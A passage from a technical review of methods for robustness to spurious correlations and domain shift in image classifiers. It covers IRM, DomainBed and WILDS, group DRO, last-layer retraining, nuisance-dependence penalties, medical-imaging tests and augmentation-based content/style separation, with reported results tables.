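|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour agrees with shape | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0.800 | 0.956 |
| Colour disagrees | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.294 |

Ideal IRM ignores colour, but the relaxed version depends on it even more than ERM does. The relaxed version requires only that the slope of the loss with respect to the scale of the outputs be zero in both environments. Its output is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling the outputs up would therefore raise the loss when they agree and lower it when they disagree, and these effects cancel exactly in both environments. More environments of this kind wouldn't help, because the sum of the two effects is linear in the reliability of colour, so if it is zero in two environments, it is zero in all of them.

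In a test environment where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the loss is 0.18 for ideal IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for relaxed IRM. All three still choose the label that shape indicates, so each is right 90% of the time and they differ only in confidence. Kamath and colleagues also confirm that relaxed IRM finds the right answer on the original Colored MNIST numbers. V-REx avoids this failure because, among classifiers that treat the two labels alike, the best one with equal losses in both training environments uses shape alone.

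### Is the cause always the best feature?

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which an effect of the label is the better choice. Ten binary inputs determine the label, except that noise flips it in 20% of cases. Another input, W, records those flips almost perfectly in the two training environments but is random in the test environment. The remaining input, Z, equals the label 90% of the time and W otherwise.

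| Classifier uses | Error, training 1 | Error, training 2 | Error, test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Predicting from the causes gives the same error in all three environments, but predicting from Z gives a much lower error in each, because the way Z copies the label never changes. The training data does not guarantee this stability, since W also looked reliable in both training environments. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore ask the user to state which parts of the process may change and then calculate the worst error a classifier could have under those assumptions.

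In image classification, it isn't clear whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, and Arjovsky and colleagues discuss both views. A handwritten digit is an effect of the number the writer had in mind, but a label from a paid annotator is an effect of the image. If annotators label images in nearly the same way across environments, the relation between image and label hardly changes, and ERM should do well without any special method.

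### Diversity matters, and so does coverage

The full formula behind Zhou and colleagues' 1/γ² rule is

n ∝ k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where n is the number of examples needed per environment, k the number of core dimensions, d the total number of dimensions, |E| the number of environments and γ the separation between them in a nuisance feature's average value. Multiplying both sides by |E| gives the total number of examples, k(d − k)/γ², which doesn't depend on |E|. Dividing the same data among more environments therefore gains nothing unless the new environments differ more.

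This holds only if the environments vary the nuisance in every direction, which takes enough environments. With d − k nuisance dimensions, Zhou and colleagues' condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. So diversity matters more than number only once there are enough environments to cover the nuisance features, or if the features have some helpful structure. Zhou and colleagues' simulations had such structure, because their 20 features, 4 of them core, were separate and a method could test them one at a time. With four environments, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features found from 20% to 100%, even though the general condition would have required 17 environments.

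Their tests on image datasets are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant reducing the bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0, which also weakens the confounding. ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, and IRM's from 74% to 86%. Because ERM gained more than IRM, most of the improvement probably came from the weaker confounding, not from better use of the environment labels. On a version of Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 7 points in the worst group (61% against 54%) even when the environments didn't differ at all, so differences between environments can't explain that advantage.

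Zhou and colleagues build their computationally hard cases as follows:

1. Take a sparse-recovery problem, in which a hidden combination of a few input columns carries all the information about the label. Assume that exhaustive search can find it from a moderate number of examples but that no fast algorithm can.
2. Draw fresh data from this problem for each environment, so that the hidden combination has the same relation to the label everywhere.
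3. Add one nuisance column, equal to the label times a strength that differs between environments, plus noise.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption in step 1 follows from better-known conjectures about hard problems. The difficulty also comes entirely from that step, because the core feature is hard to find with or without a nuisance. The added column is easy to detect, since its correlation with the label varies between environments. The difficulty of finding the core feature seems less of a concern for photographs, where networks trained on random backgrounds do learn to recognise the objects.

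In a separate simulation, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. There are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20, so exhaustive search can try them all, but with more features the number soon becomes too large to check.

### How many domains are enough?

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many environments, or domains, a learner must see to do well on almost all others. They do not look for invariant features. They assume the domains are a random sample from a larger population, and that at least one available classifier has an error below τ − α in all of them. The learner must find a classifier with an error of at most τ in all but a small fraction of the population.

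The answer depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. It is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every subset, some classifier has an error below τ − α on each domain in the subset and above τ on each of the others. For example, let τ = 0.30 and α = 0.04, and suppose the only classifiers are "follow shape", "follow colour" and their opposites. Take two domains where shape is right 75% of the time, and let colour be right 90% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. Following shape has an error below 0.26 in both domains, and its opposite has an error above 0.30 in both. Following colour has an error below 0.26 only in the first, and its opposite only in the second. Every subset is covered, so the dimension is at least 2. Three domains have eight subsets, each needing a different classifier, and there are only four classifiers, so the dimension is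 exactly 2.

Dwork and colleagues prove that this dimension gives the number of domains needed, up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on the required accuracy. The dimension is at most a constant times d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Large neural networks have a huge VC dimension, so this bound is of little practical use for image classifiers. The number of domains actually needed may be far smaller, and the dimension is 1 if all the domains are similar enough.

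The learner in their proof picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the training domains. It picks shape when given both kinds of domain in the example, but colour when given only the two Colored MNIST training environments, where colour's worst error is 20% and shape's is 25%. Their guarantee doesn't cover this failure, since a domain with reversed colours that is missing from the sample is presumably rare in the population. IRM and V-REx are designed to handle such domains, so they need stronger assumptions.

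### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020 there were many methods for learning from several domains, and each new one seemed to beat the last. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that uneven tuning explained much of this, and built a test suite called DomainBed to compare the methods on equal terms:

1. Take a dataset with several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Hold out one domain for testing, train on the others, and repeat with each domain in turn.
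2. Give every method the same network and the same number of random draws of its settings.
3. Choose among the runs by a rule fixed in advance. The usual rule takes the run with the best accuracy on unseen images from the training domains.

Under these conditions, no method reliably beat ERM. Krueger and colleagues later put V-REx through four of the datasets and found the same:

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
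|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

The domains in PACS and OfficeHome are mostly visual styles, which few real systems have to handle. WILDS, a collection of datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), uses differences between domains that arise in practice. Its tasks include identifying animals in camera-trap photos from new locations and detecting tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. ERM did much worse on the new domains than on familiar ones, and methods such as IRM didn't reliably close the gap.

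Later work has not overturned either result. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) still treats it as established that the conventional methods don't consistently beat ERM when model selection is fair. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues cited both DomainBed and WILDS as evidence that invariant learning helps in some cases but not others.

### Why does ordinary training keep up?

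The Colored MNIST results are the most surprising in the table, because IRM was designed for this dataset and had previously beaten ERM on it by 50 points. Part of the explanation is that DomainBed averages over three test domains, only one of which reverses the colours seen in training. A network that scored 73% on each of the other two and 10% on the reversed one would average 52%.

The selection rule probably explains the rest. IRM avoids colour only if λ is large enough, and avoiding colour lowers its accuracy on the training domains. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, IRM's training accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 87.4% for ERM. Selecting for accuracy on the training domains will therefore rule out the settings that make IRM work. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the earlier, better scores on Colored MNIST came from tuning on the test set. In effect, IRM needs an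 auxiliary signal beyond the environment labels: data from an environment where the shortcut fails.

But the selection rule can't be the only explanation. WILDS generally provides validation images from domains in neither the training nor the test set, and the specialised methods still had no reliable advantage on this benchmark.

The environments in these benchmarks may also provide little information about the nuisance. IRM can reject a feature only if its relation to the label changes between environments. In PACS, the domains differ mainly in how the pictures look, and a drawing of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one. Krueger and colleagues note that if the inputs change but their relation to the label doesn't, any predictor built on the full input already counts as invariant, so IRM shouldn't be expected to improve on ERM. Zhou and colleagues suggest that DomainBed's shifts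 are subtle and spread over many dimensions, unlike the single strong shift in Colored MNIST or Waterbirds.

One simple proposed check is to measure how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. In the Colored MNIST training data, the correlation for colour is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, while for shape it is 0.5 in both. If no feature's correlation varies much in a network's representation, collecting images from more varied environments is likely to help more than collecting more images from similar ones.

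Vuong and colleagues blame the methods instead. They argue that a classifier can generalise only if it is optimal in every training domain and its representation keeps all the information in the core features. Many methods add a further requirement, such as a representation with the same distribution in every domain, and may discard some of that information to meet it. Suppose 80% of the birds at a coastal site are waterbirds, compared with 10% at a forest site. A representation that has the same distribution at both sites can't fully record which birds are waterbirds.

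This account seems right for methods that match distributions, but it doesn't apply to every case. In Colored MNIST, the best use of colour differs between the training environments, so no classifier that outputs probabilities is optimal in both. A method has to give up some training accuracy to succeed. Vuong and colleagues exclude such data by assuming that, within each environment, the nuisance adds nothing once the core feature is known.

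In one exception to ERM's record, methods that combine several networks, or average one network's weights over the course of training, have beaten it by a wide margin on these benchmarks. Vuong and colleagues suggest that this is because several networks together retain more of the core features than one does. Such methods can work without environment labels, so their success is evidence that, on these benchmarks, losing core features does at least as much harm as keeping nuisance ones.

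## What does labelling the nuisance itself achieve?

If every training image has a label for the nuisance, such as "water" or "land", a method doesn't have to discover the nuisance by comparing environments. In the digit example, whoever supplies the colour labels has already decided that colour is the feature to ignore. The evidence below concerns partial confounding unless stated otherwise.

### Training for the worst group

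Sagawa and colleagues used nuisance labels to divide the training data into groups, and then minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n_g examples i in group g.

This is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Every group has a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats two steps:

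1. Draw an example, multiply its group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1. Groups with high losses gain weight.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight.

On its own, this didn't work reliably. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so there is almost nothing left to reduce in the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalising large weights much more strongly or by ending training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

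| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Without the group labels, the same restrictions made things worse. A network that can't fit every example will get some wrong, and when it is trained with ERM, those are the rare ones.

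Networks also generalise less well to small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. At C = 2, their best value, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Sampling all groups equally often, without adjusting the group weights during training, reached 88.0% and 83.3%, so most of the gain comes from balancing the groups.

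### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network with nuisance labels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether that is necessary. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has two stages:

1. Train a network with ERM on the confounded data, using no nuisance labels.
2. Discard its last layer and compute the representation z of each image in a small dataset where all groups are equally large. Fit a new last layer to these representations by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

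The second stage used a balanced subset of the validation images. It repeated the fit on ten random subsets and averaged the weights. The penalty strength is the only setting to tune.

The next table compares worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50 models, all pretrained on ImageNet. "Balanced subset" means ordinary training on a sample of the training set in which every group is the size of the smallest one. The group DRO figures are those reported by Sagawa and colleagues.

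| Method | Where it uses nuisance labels to fit the network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Balanced subset | training set | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | training set | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

DFR needs no more labelled images than the other methods already use to choose their settings. The balanced subset is strikingly small, with at most 4 × 56 = 224 images on Waterbirds and 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 on CelebA, but finding those images requires labelling more. On Waterbirds, someone has to check the backgrounds of all 1,113 waterbirds to find the 56 on land, and of about 1,100 landbirds to find 56 on water. Training on 224 images presumably works only because the network has already learned a great deal from ImageNet.

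DFR's success suggests that the ERM-trained network had already encoded the bird but gave it too little weight in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of confounding and replacing the background with plain grey at test time.

| Training images | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---:|---:|
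| Background matches the label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a conflicting example recognised the birds once the background was gone. But the network in the last row, trained on grey backgrounds, did about as badly on normal images as the one trained at 95%, even though it couldn't have learned a link between water and waterbirds. Some of the errors in the worst group may therefore come from clutter that the network hasn't learned to ignore, rather than from a shortcut.

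These networks started from ImageNet weights, so their knowledge of birds may have come from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed the nuisance, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the nuisance correctly predicted the core feature in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. When it did so in every training image, the original networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer still recovered the digits and clothes well, but not the cars and trucks.

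Under partial confounding, the auxiliary signal may be needed only to choose between features that the network already encodes. Under full confounding, whether the network encodes the core feature depends on how hard that feature is to learn compared with the nuisance. The second stage of DFR also needs examples in which the core feature and the nuisance conflict, which fully confounded data don't contain.

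The problem isn't always in the last layer. Retraining only that layer on stylised images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the entire network on them gave 81%. Reweighting existing features thus achieved about a fifth of the change. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks can discard key attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

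### Penalising dependence on the nuisance

DFR leaves the background in the representation and retrains the last layer not to use it. One can also use the labels to remove the background from the representation. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) does this in two parts.

The method first weights every image by u(y, v) = P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where y is the label and v the nuisance. This makes label and nuisance independent in the weighted data. In Waterbirds, the weights are 14.7 for a waterbird on land, 5.2 for a landbird on water, 0.78 for a landbird on land and 0.27 for a waterbird on water.

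They then penalise differences between the representations of images with different nuisance values. With φ for the representation and h for the last layer, training minimises

Σ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ on water, φ on land),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference in average value that any function from a chosen class can show between the two sets of representations. With the class they use, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

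The method needs both the weights and the penalty. Without the weights, label and nuisance are still correlated, so the penalty would discourage the network from recognising birds. But weighting alone makes the 56 waterbirds on land count as 825, so the result depends heavily on a few photographs. The penalty reduces the resulting variance by excluding solutions that use the background.

Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD is at most τ in the weighted population, changing the correlation between bird and background cannot raise the expected loss by 2τ or more. The proof assumes, among other things, that the representation determines the label and that every combination of label and nuisance occurs in the training distribution, a condition called overlap. Full confounding violates overlap because some combinations are missing, and reweighting cannot add them.

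In adversarial removal, a second classifier learns to predict the nuisance from the network's representation, while the network learns a representation that makes this prediction inaccurate. The network minimises L(label) − λL(nuisance), where each L is a cross-entropy loss, and the second classifier minimises L(nuisance). Programmers implement this by reversing the sign of the gradient where it passes from the second classifier into the network.

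In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), Park, Kim and colleagues instead constrain how the last layer uses the representation. They compute the average representation of each group. Differences between backgrounds within a class give a nuisance direction, and differences between classes on the same background give a core direction. Training then penalises weights that point along the nuisance direction and rewards weights that point along the core direction. With a pretrained ResNet-50, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA.

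A lead of a few points on these datasets means little. Park and colleagues list group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, a figure taken from another team's comparison, while the original group DRO paper reports 91.4%. Published ERM results on Waterbirds also range from 60% to 75%. The large gain over ERM does appear across the comparisons.

### A test on medical images

Most of these results depend on ImageNet pretraining and on two datasets. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of the methods on three others, training the networks from scratch:

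- **Morpho-MNIST** consists of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the nuisance was whether the strokes were thin or thick.
- **CheXpert** consists of chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the nuisance was the patient's sex.
- **OCT** consists of cross-sectional scans of the retina. The task was to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina), and the nuisance was an artificial filter that removed a band of spatial frequencies.

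The training data were sampled so that nuisance and label agreed in 95% of the images. Except in adversarial removal, the representation had two parts, one for predicting the label and one for predicting the nuisance. Some methods added a penalty on the dependence between the parts, measured by distance correlation, an estimate of mutual information, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Rebalancing repeats images from the rare groups until nuisance and label are no longer correlated.

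The table gives AUROC and leakage for each dataset. AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, measured on test data where nuisance and label agree only 5% of the time. Leakage is a probe's accuracy at predicting the nuisance from the part of the representation meant for the label. Chance is 50% for both.

| Method | Digits, AUROC | Digits, leakage | X-rays, AUROC | X-rays, leakage | Retina, AUROC | Retina, leakage |
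|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 88 | 80 | 46 | 85 | 74 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 84 | 67 | 90 | 80 |
| Adversarial removal | 96 | 59 | 64 | 69 | 93 | 76 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 64 | 49 | 76 | 88 | 77 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 | 52 | 85 | 54 | 98 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 48 | 85 | 52 | 97 | 53 |
| MMD | 91 | 72 | 49 | 82 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 | 98 | 77 | 60 | 93 | 96 |

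The X-ray results fit Makar and colleagues' argument about weighting. Penalising distance correlation achieved almost nothing on the confounded data but worked well after rebalancing. Rebalancing alone worked nearly as well, although it left more information about sex in the representation. The exception is mutual information, which worked without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to converge on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

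Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler reason may be that this benchmark compares the distribution of one part of the representation with that of the other, whereas Makar and colleagues compare the representations of images with different nuisance values. Two parts that were exact copies would have the same distribution, and so incur almost no penalty, despite being completely dependent. The poor result therefore probably doesn't count against Makar and colleagues' method.

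The benefit also grew as the confounding got stronger. On the digits, no method clearly improved on ERM when the correlation was 85% or lower, but at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30 points of AUROC. On the X-rays, several methods helped at 70% to 85%.

### What happens to the nuisances nobody labelled?

All these methods address a nuisance that somebody has named. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when there is also one that nobody has named. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, in which each image shows a car pasted onto a background with a second object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys and next to objects like fire hydrants, and country cars on forest roads and next to animals like cows. The background and the second object each match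 the car in 95% of the training images, independently, so both mismatch in only 0.25%.

A ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 97.6% on test images weighted like the training set. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when one or both cues were mismatched.

| Nuisance labels in training | Method | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
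| Both | Group DRO | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Both | DFR | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Background only | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background only | DFR | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object only | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object only | DFR | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Labelling one nuisance made the network rely more on the other. This is expected when the backgrounds are balanced, because the object still matches the car 95% of the time in the balanced data and becomes the best shortcut left. Labelling one nuisance wasn't harmful overall, since every method in the table still did better than ERM when both cues mismatched.

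Labelling both nuisances helps but leaves fewer examples per group. Two binary nuisances and a binary label give eight groups, and a subset balanced across them keeps only 1% of the training data. Training on such a subset reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 71.1%.

Li and colleagues also found a nuisance in ImageNet that apparently nobody had thought to label. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. They created a test set called ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every validation image. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

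ImageNet has no nuisance labels, so the experiments there altered the training images instead. Replacing textures or backgrounds increased the accuracy gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points. Each class has only 50 validation images, so this 6-point difference amounts to three photographs, and the evidence of a trade-off is much weaker than on UrbanCars.

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as changed textures, changed backgrounds or added watermarks, and one for unaltered images. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image resembles and weights the last layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses shrank to 2.1 points for a mismatched background, 2.7 for a mismatched object and 5.9 for both. On ImageNet, the drop caused by the watermark shrank from 25.4 points to 6.2, and the background gap from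 5.2 to 3.8. The method doesn't need a nuisance label for each image, but someone still has to list the nuisances and know how to alter them.

### Choosing among many labels

Recording every possible nuisance is impractical because 12 binary labels and a binary target already produce 8,192 possible groups, most of them empty in any realistic dataset. In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) therefore select the labels that matter. Their example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Camera quality affects the photograph and may be correlated with the disease, so it can become a shortcut. High sugar intake may cause the disease but doesn't otherwise change the photograph, so there is no need to remove it.

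They apply two tests to each recorded label V:

1. Discard V if it is independent of the target once the other recorded labels are known, because it then offers no shortcut.
2. Of the rest, keep V only if the image contains information about it beyond what the target and the other labels explain.

Independence tests work badly on whole images because images have too many dimensions. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half the data to predict all the recorded labels from the image, and run the second test on its predictions for the other half. They then weight the data and penalise dependence, much as Makar and colleagues do, but in a form that allows several nuisances, each with any number of values.

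The method was tested on a version of Waterbirds with 12 recorded labels. Two were real shortcuts: the background, which matched the bird 75% of the time, and small black patches imitating camera faults, which matched it 65% of the time. The other ten affected the target but not the image. The method picked exactly the two shortcuts in all 10 simulations, but in only one when the tests used the raw images.

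Results on real retinal photographs were less clear. The only nuisance was again an artificial black patch, which matched the presence or absence of disease 90% of the time in training. When the correlation was reversed at test time, AUROC was 0.72 with the method and 0.69 with ERM, a difference of about one standard error. The method also requires overlap for the selected nuisances, and it can select only from recorded labels.

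## How do augmentation and paired images teach invariance?

Augmentation makes new images, so unlike reweighting, it can supply groups that are missing from the training data. For example, it can change the background of a waterbird image from water to land. By choosing what to change, the designer signals which factors the network should ignore.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) describes this in causal terms. In its model, a hidden common cause affects the label and the environment. For example, the country where someone takes a photograph affects which animal and landscape appear in it. The environment determines the image features h_d, such as the landscape's colours, and the label determines the features h_y, such as the animal's shape. The image is x = f(h_d, h_y).

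To break the link between animal and landscape, someone could intervene in the world, for instance by taking a cow to the desert. Augmentation can simulate this if altering the finished image has the same effect as altering h_d before the image existed:

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

where do(h_d) means that h_d gets a random value from outside the system. Rotating a picture of a digit meets this condition, because the result is the same as if the writer had tilted the paper. Recolouring a whole photograph to turn green pasture into sand meets it only roughly, because it recolours the cow too.

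Augmentation doesn't have to match the nuisance features perfectly to help. In a simulation with five nuisance and five core dimensions, adding noise to all five nuisance dimensions gave the same error as using the core features alone. Under some conditions, adding noise to core features as well still gave lower error than no augmentation.

Ilse and colleagues also proposed a way to choose augmentations from candidates such as rotation, scaling and hue changes. For each candidate, they trained a classifier to recognise the environment from augmented images, and kept the one that made this classifier least accurate. They then trained on the augmented images with ERM. Nuisance and label were partly confounded in all three datasets.

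| Dataset | No augmentation | Selected augmentations | Every augmentation on the list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The Colored MNIST result is close to the 75% ceiling for a classifier that ignores colour, and well above IRM's 66.9%. The last column shows that more augmentation isn't always better. On PACS, random rotation alone hurt performance badly. An augmentation can remove useful information even when it preserves the label. Rotation does this because animals and people in pictures are usually upright, and a network can use that to classify them.

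The selection rule needs environment labels but doesn't use class labels, which makes it weaker than it seems. In Colored MNIST, an image's only clue to its environment is whether colour agrees with shape, which happens 65% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Even the best possible environment classifier would be right 52.5% of the time, and destroying either colour or shape would remove the clue. The rule probably selected colour because the list of augmentations included hue changes but nothing designed to scramble shapes. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the list takes prior knowledge.

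### What pairs of images can identify

A method can pair an augmented image with the original and require the two to have similar representations, instead of treating the augmented image as one more labelled example. Self-supervised learning does this without class labels. In its contrastive form, training pulls together the representations of two views of the same image and pushes apart those of different images.

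von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove when such pairs are enough to separate two kinds of factor. *Content* is whatever the two views always share, and *style* is whatever may differ. They assume that pairs arise as follows:

1. Draw content c and style s, which may be correlated, and render an image x = f(c, s).
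2. Pick a random subset of the style variables and give them new values, leaving the rest of the style and all the content alone.
3. Render the second image, x̃ = f(c, s̃).

An encoder g then minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the representations are spread. The first term alone would allow the encoder to give every image the same representation, and the entropy term rules this out. Contrastive learning approximates this objective when it compares each image with many others.

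According to the theorem, the best encoder outputs h(c) for some invertible function h. The representation therefore contains all the content and nothing else, but the way it encodes the content is arbitrary. If the content is wing length and beak length, the representation might hold their sum and difference, from which both lengths can be recovered. This is weaker than disentanglement, because the content factors can stay mixed with one another, though not with style.

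The result holds for unlimited data, and it needs several assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so no two combinations of factors give the same image.
- Essentially every combination of content and style has positive probability density. This allows partial confounding but excludes full confounding.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it does, it can take any value near its current one.
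- The representation has exactly as many dimensions as the content.

The proof starts from an encoder that uses only content. Its outputs for the two images in a pair always match, and it can spread them evenly, which gives the highest possible entropy. Any other encoder that does equally well must also have matching, evenly spread outputs. If its output depended on a style variable, the outputs would differ for some pairs in which that variable changes. A smooth function that spreads the content evenly over a space of the same dimension must be invertible, so no content is lost.

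What the encoder discards depends on what the augmentation changes. If the augmentation changes a core feature, that feature counts as style and the encoder discards it. Random recolouring would do this to plumage colour, which helps distinguish many birds. If the augmentation leaves a nuisance fixed, the nuisance counts as content, and the entropy term rewards the encoder for keeping it. For example, flips and brightness changes don't replace a lake with a forest, so the lake counts as content. This fits Sevetlidis's finding that a penalty on changes under augmentation left the background as readable as before. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care with medical images, where discarding the wrong property could be dangerous.

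They also tested the theorem on artificial data. Content was almost perfectly recoverable in every condition (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 means the representation explains all the variation). Style was recoverable too when it depended on content, with an R² of 0.80. This is compatible with the theorem, because content then carries information about style.

### A test with rendered objects

To see how ordinary augmentations behave, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven objects. They knew every factor behind each image, so they could make pairs either by altering the finished picture or by changing chosen factors and rendering the scene again. They trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs with a contrastive loss and no labels, then tried to predict each factor from the representation. The class column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier, for which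 guessing would give 0.14. The other columns give R².

| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| New positions, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
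| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With small crops alone, the representation encoded the background colour perfectly and nothing about the object. Any two crops of one image share the same background colour, which is enough to tell many images apart, so the network could do its task, which used no labels, without learning anything else. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut, and the class could then be fully read from the representation.

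The theorem predicts that the network should encode the class in every row, because none of the alterations changes it. The network did so whenever the researchers rendered the scene again. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that altering a finished picture breaks the theorem's assumptions. Colour distortion, for instance, produces combinations of colours that no setting of the original factors could, and the network may encode some property of these combinations instead of the class. Rotating the picture moves the object as well as turning it.

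Crops and colour distortion together made the class available, but the position of the spotlight also remained readable, at 0.93. They had sampled that position independently of the class, so knowing the class can't explain the score. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that the combination isolates the class as the only content.

### Stylised ImageNet

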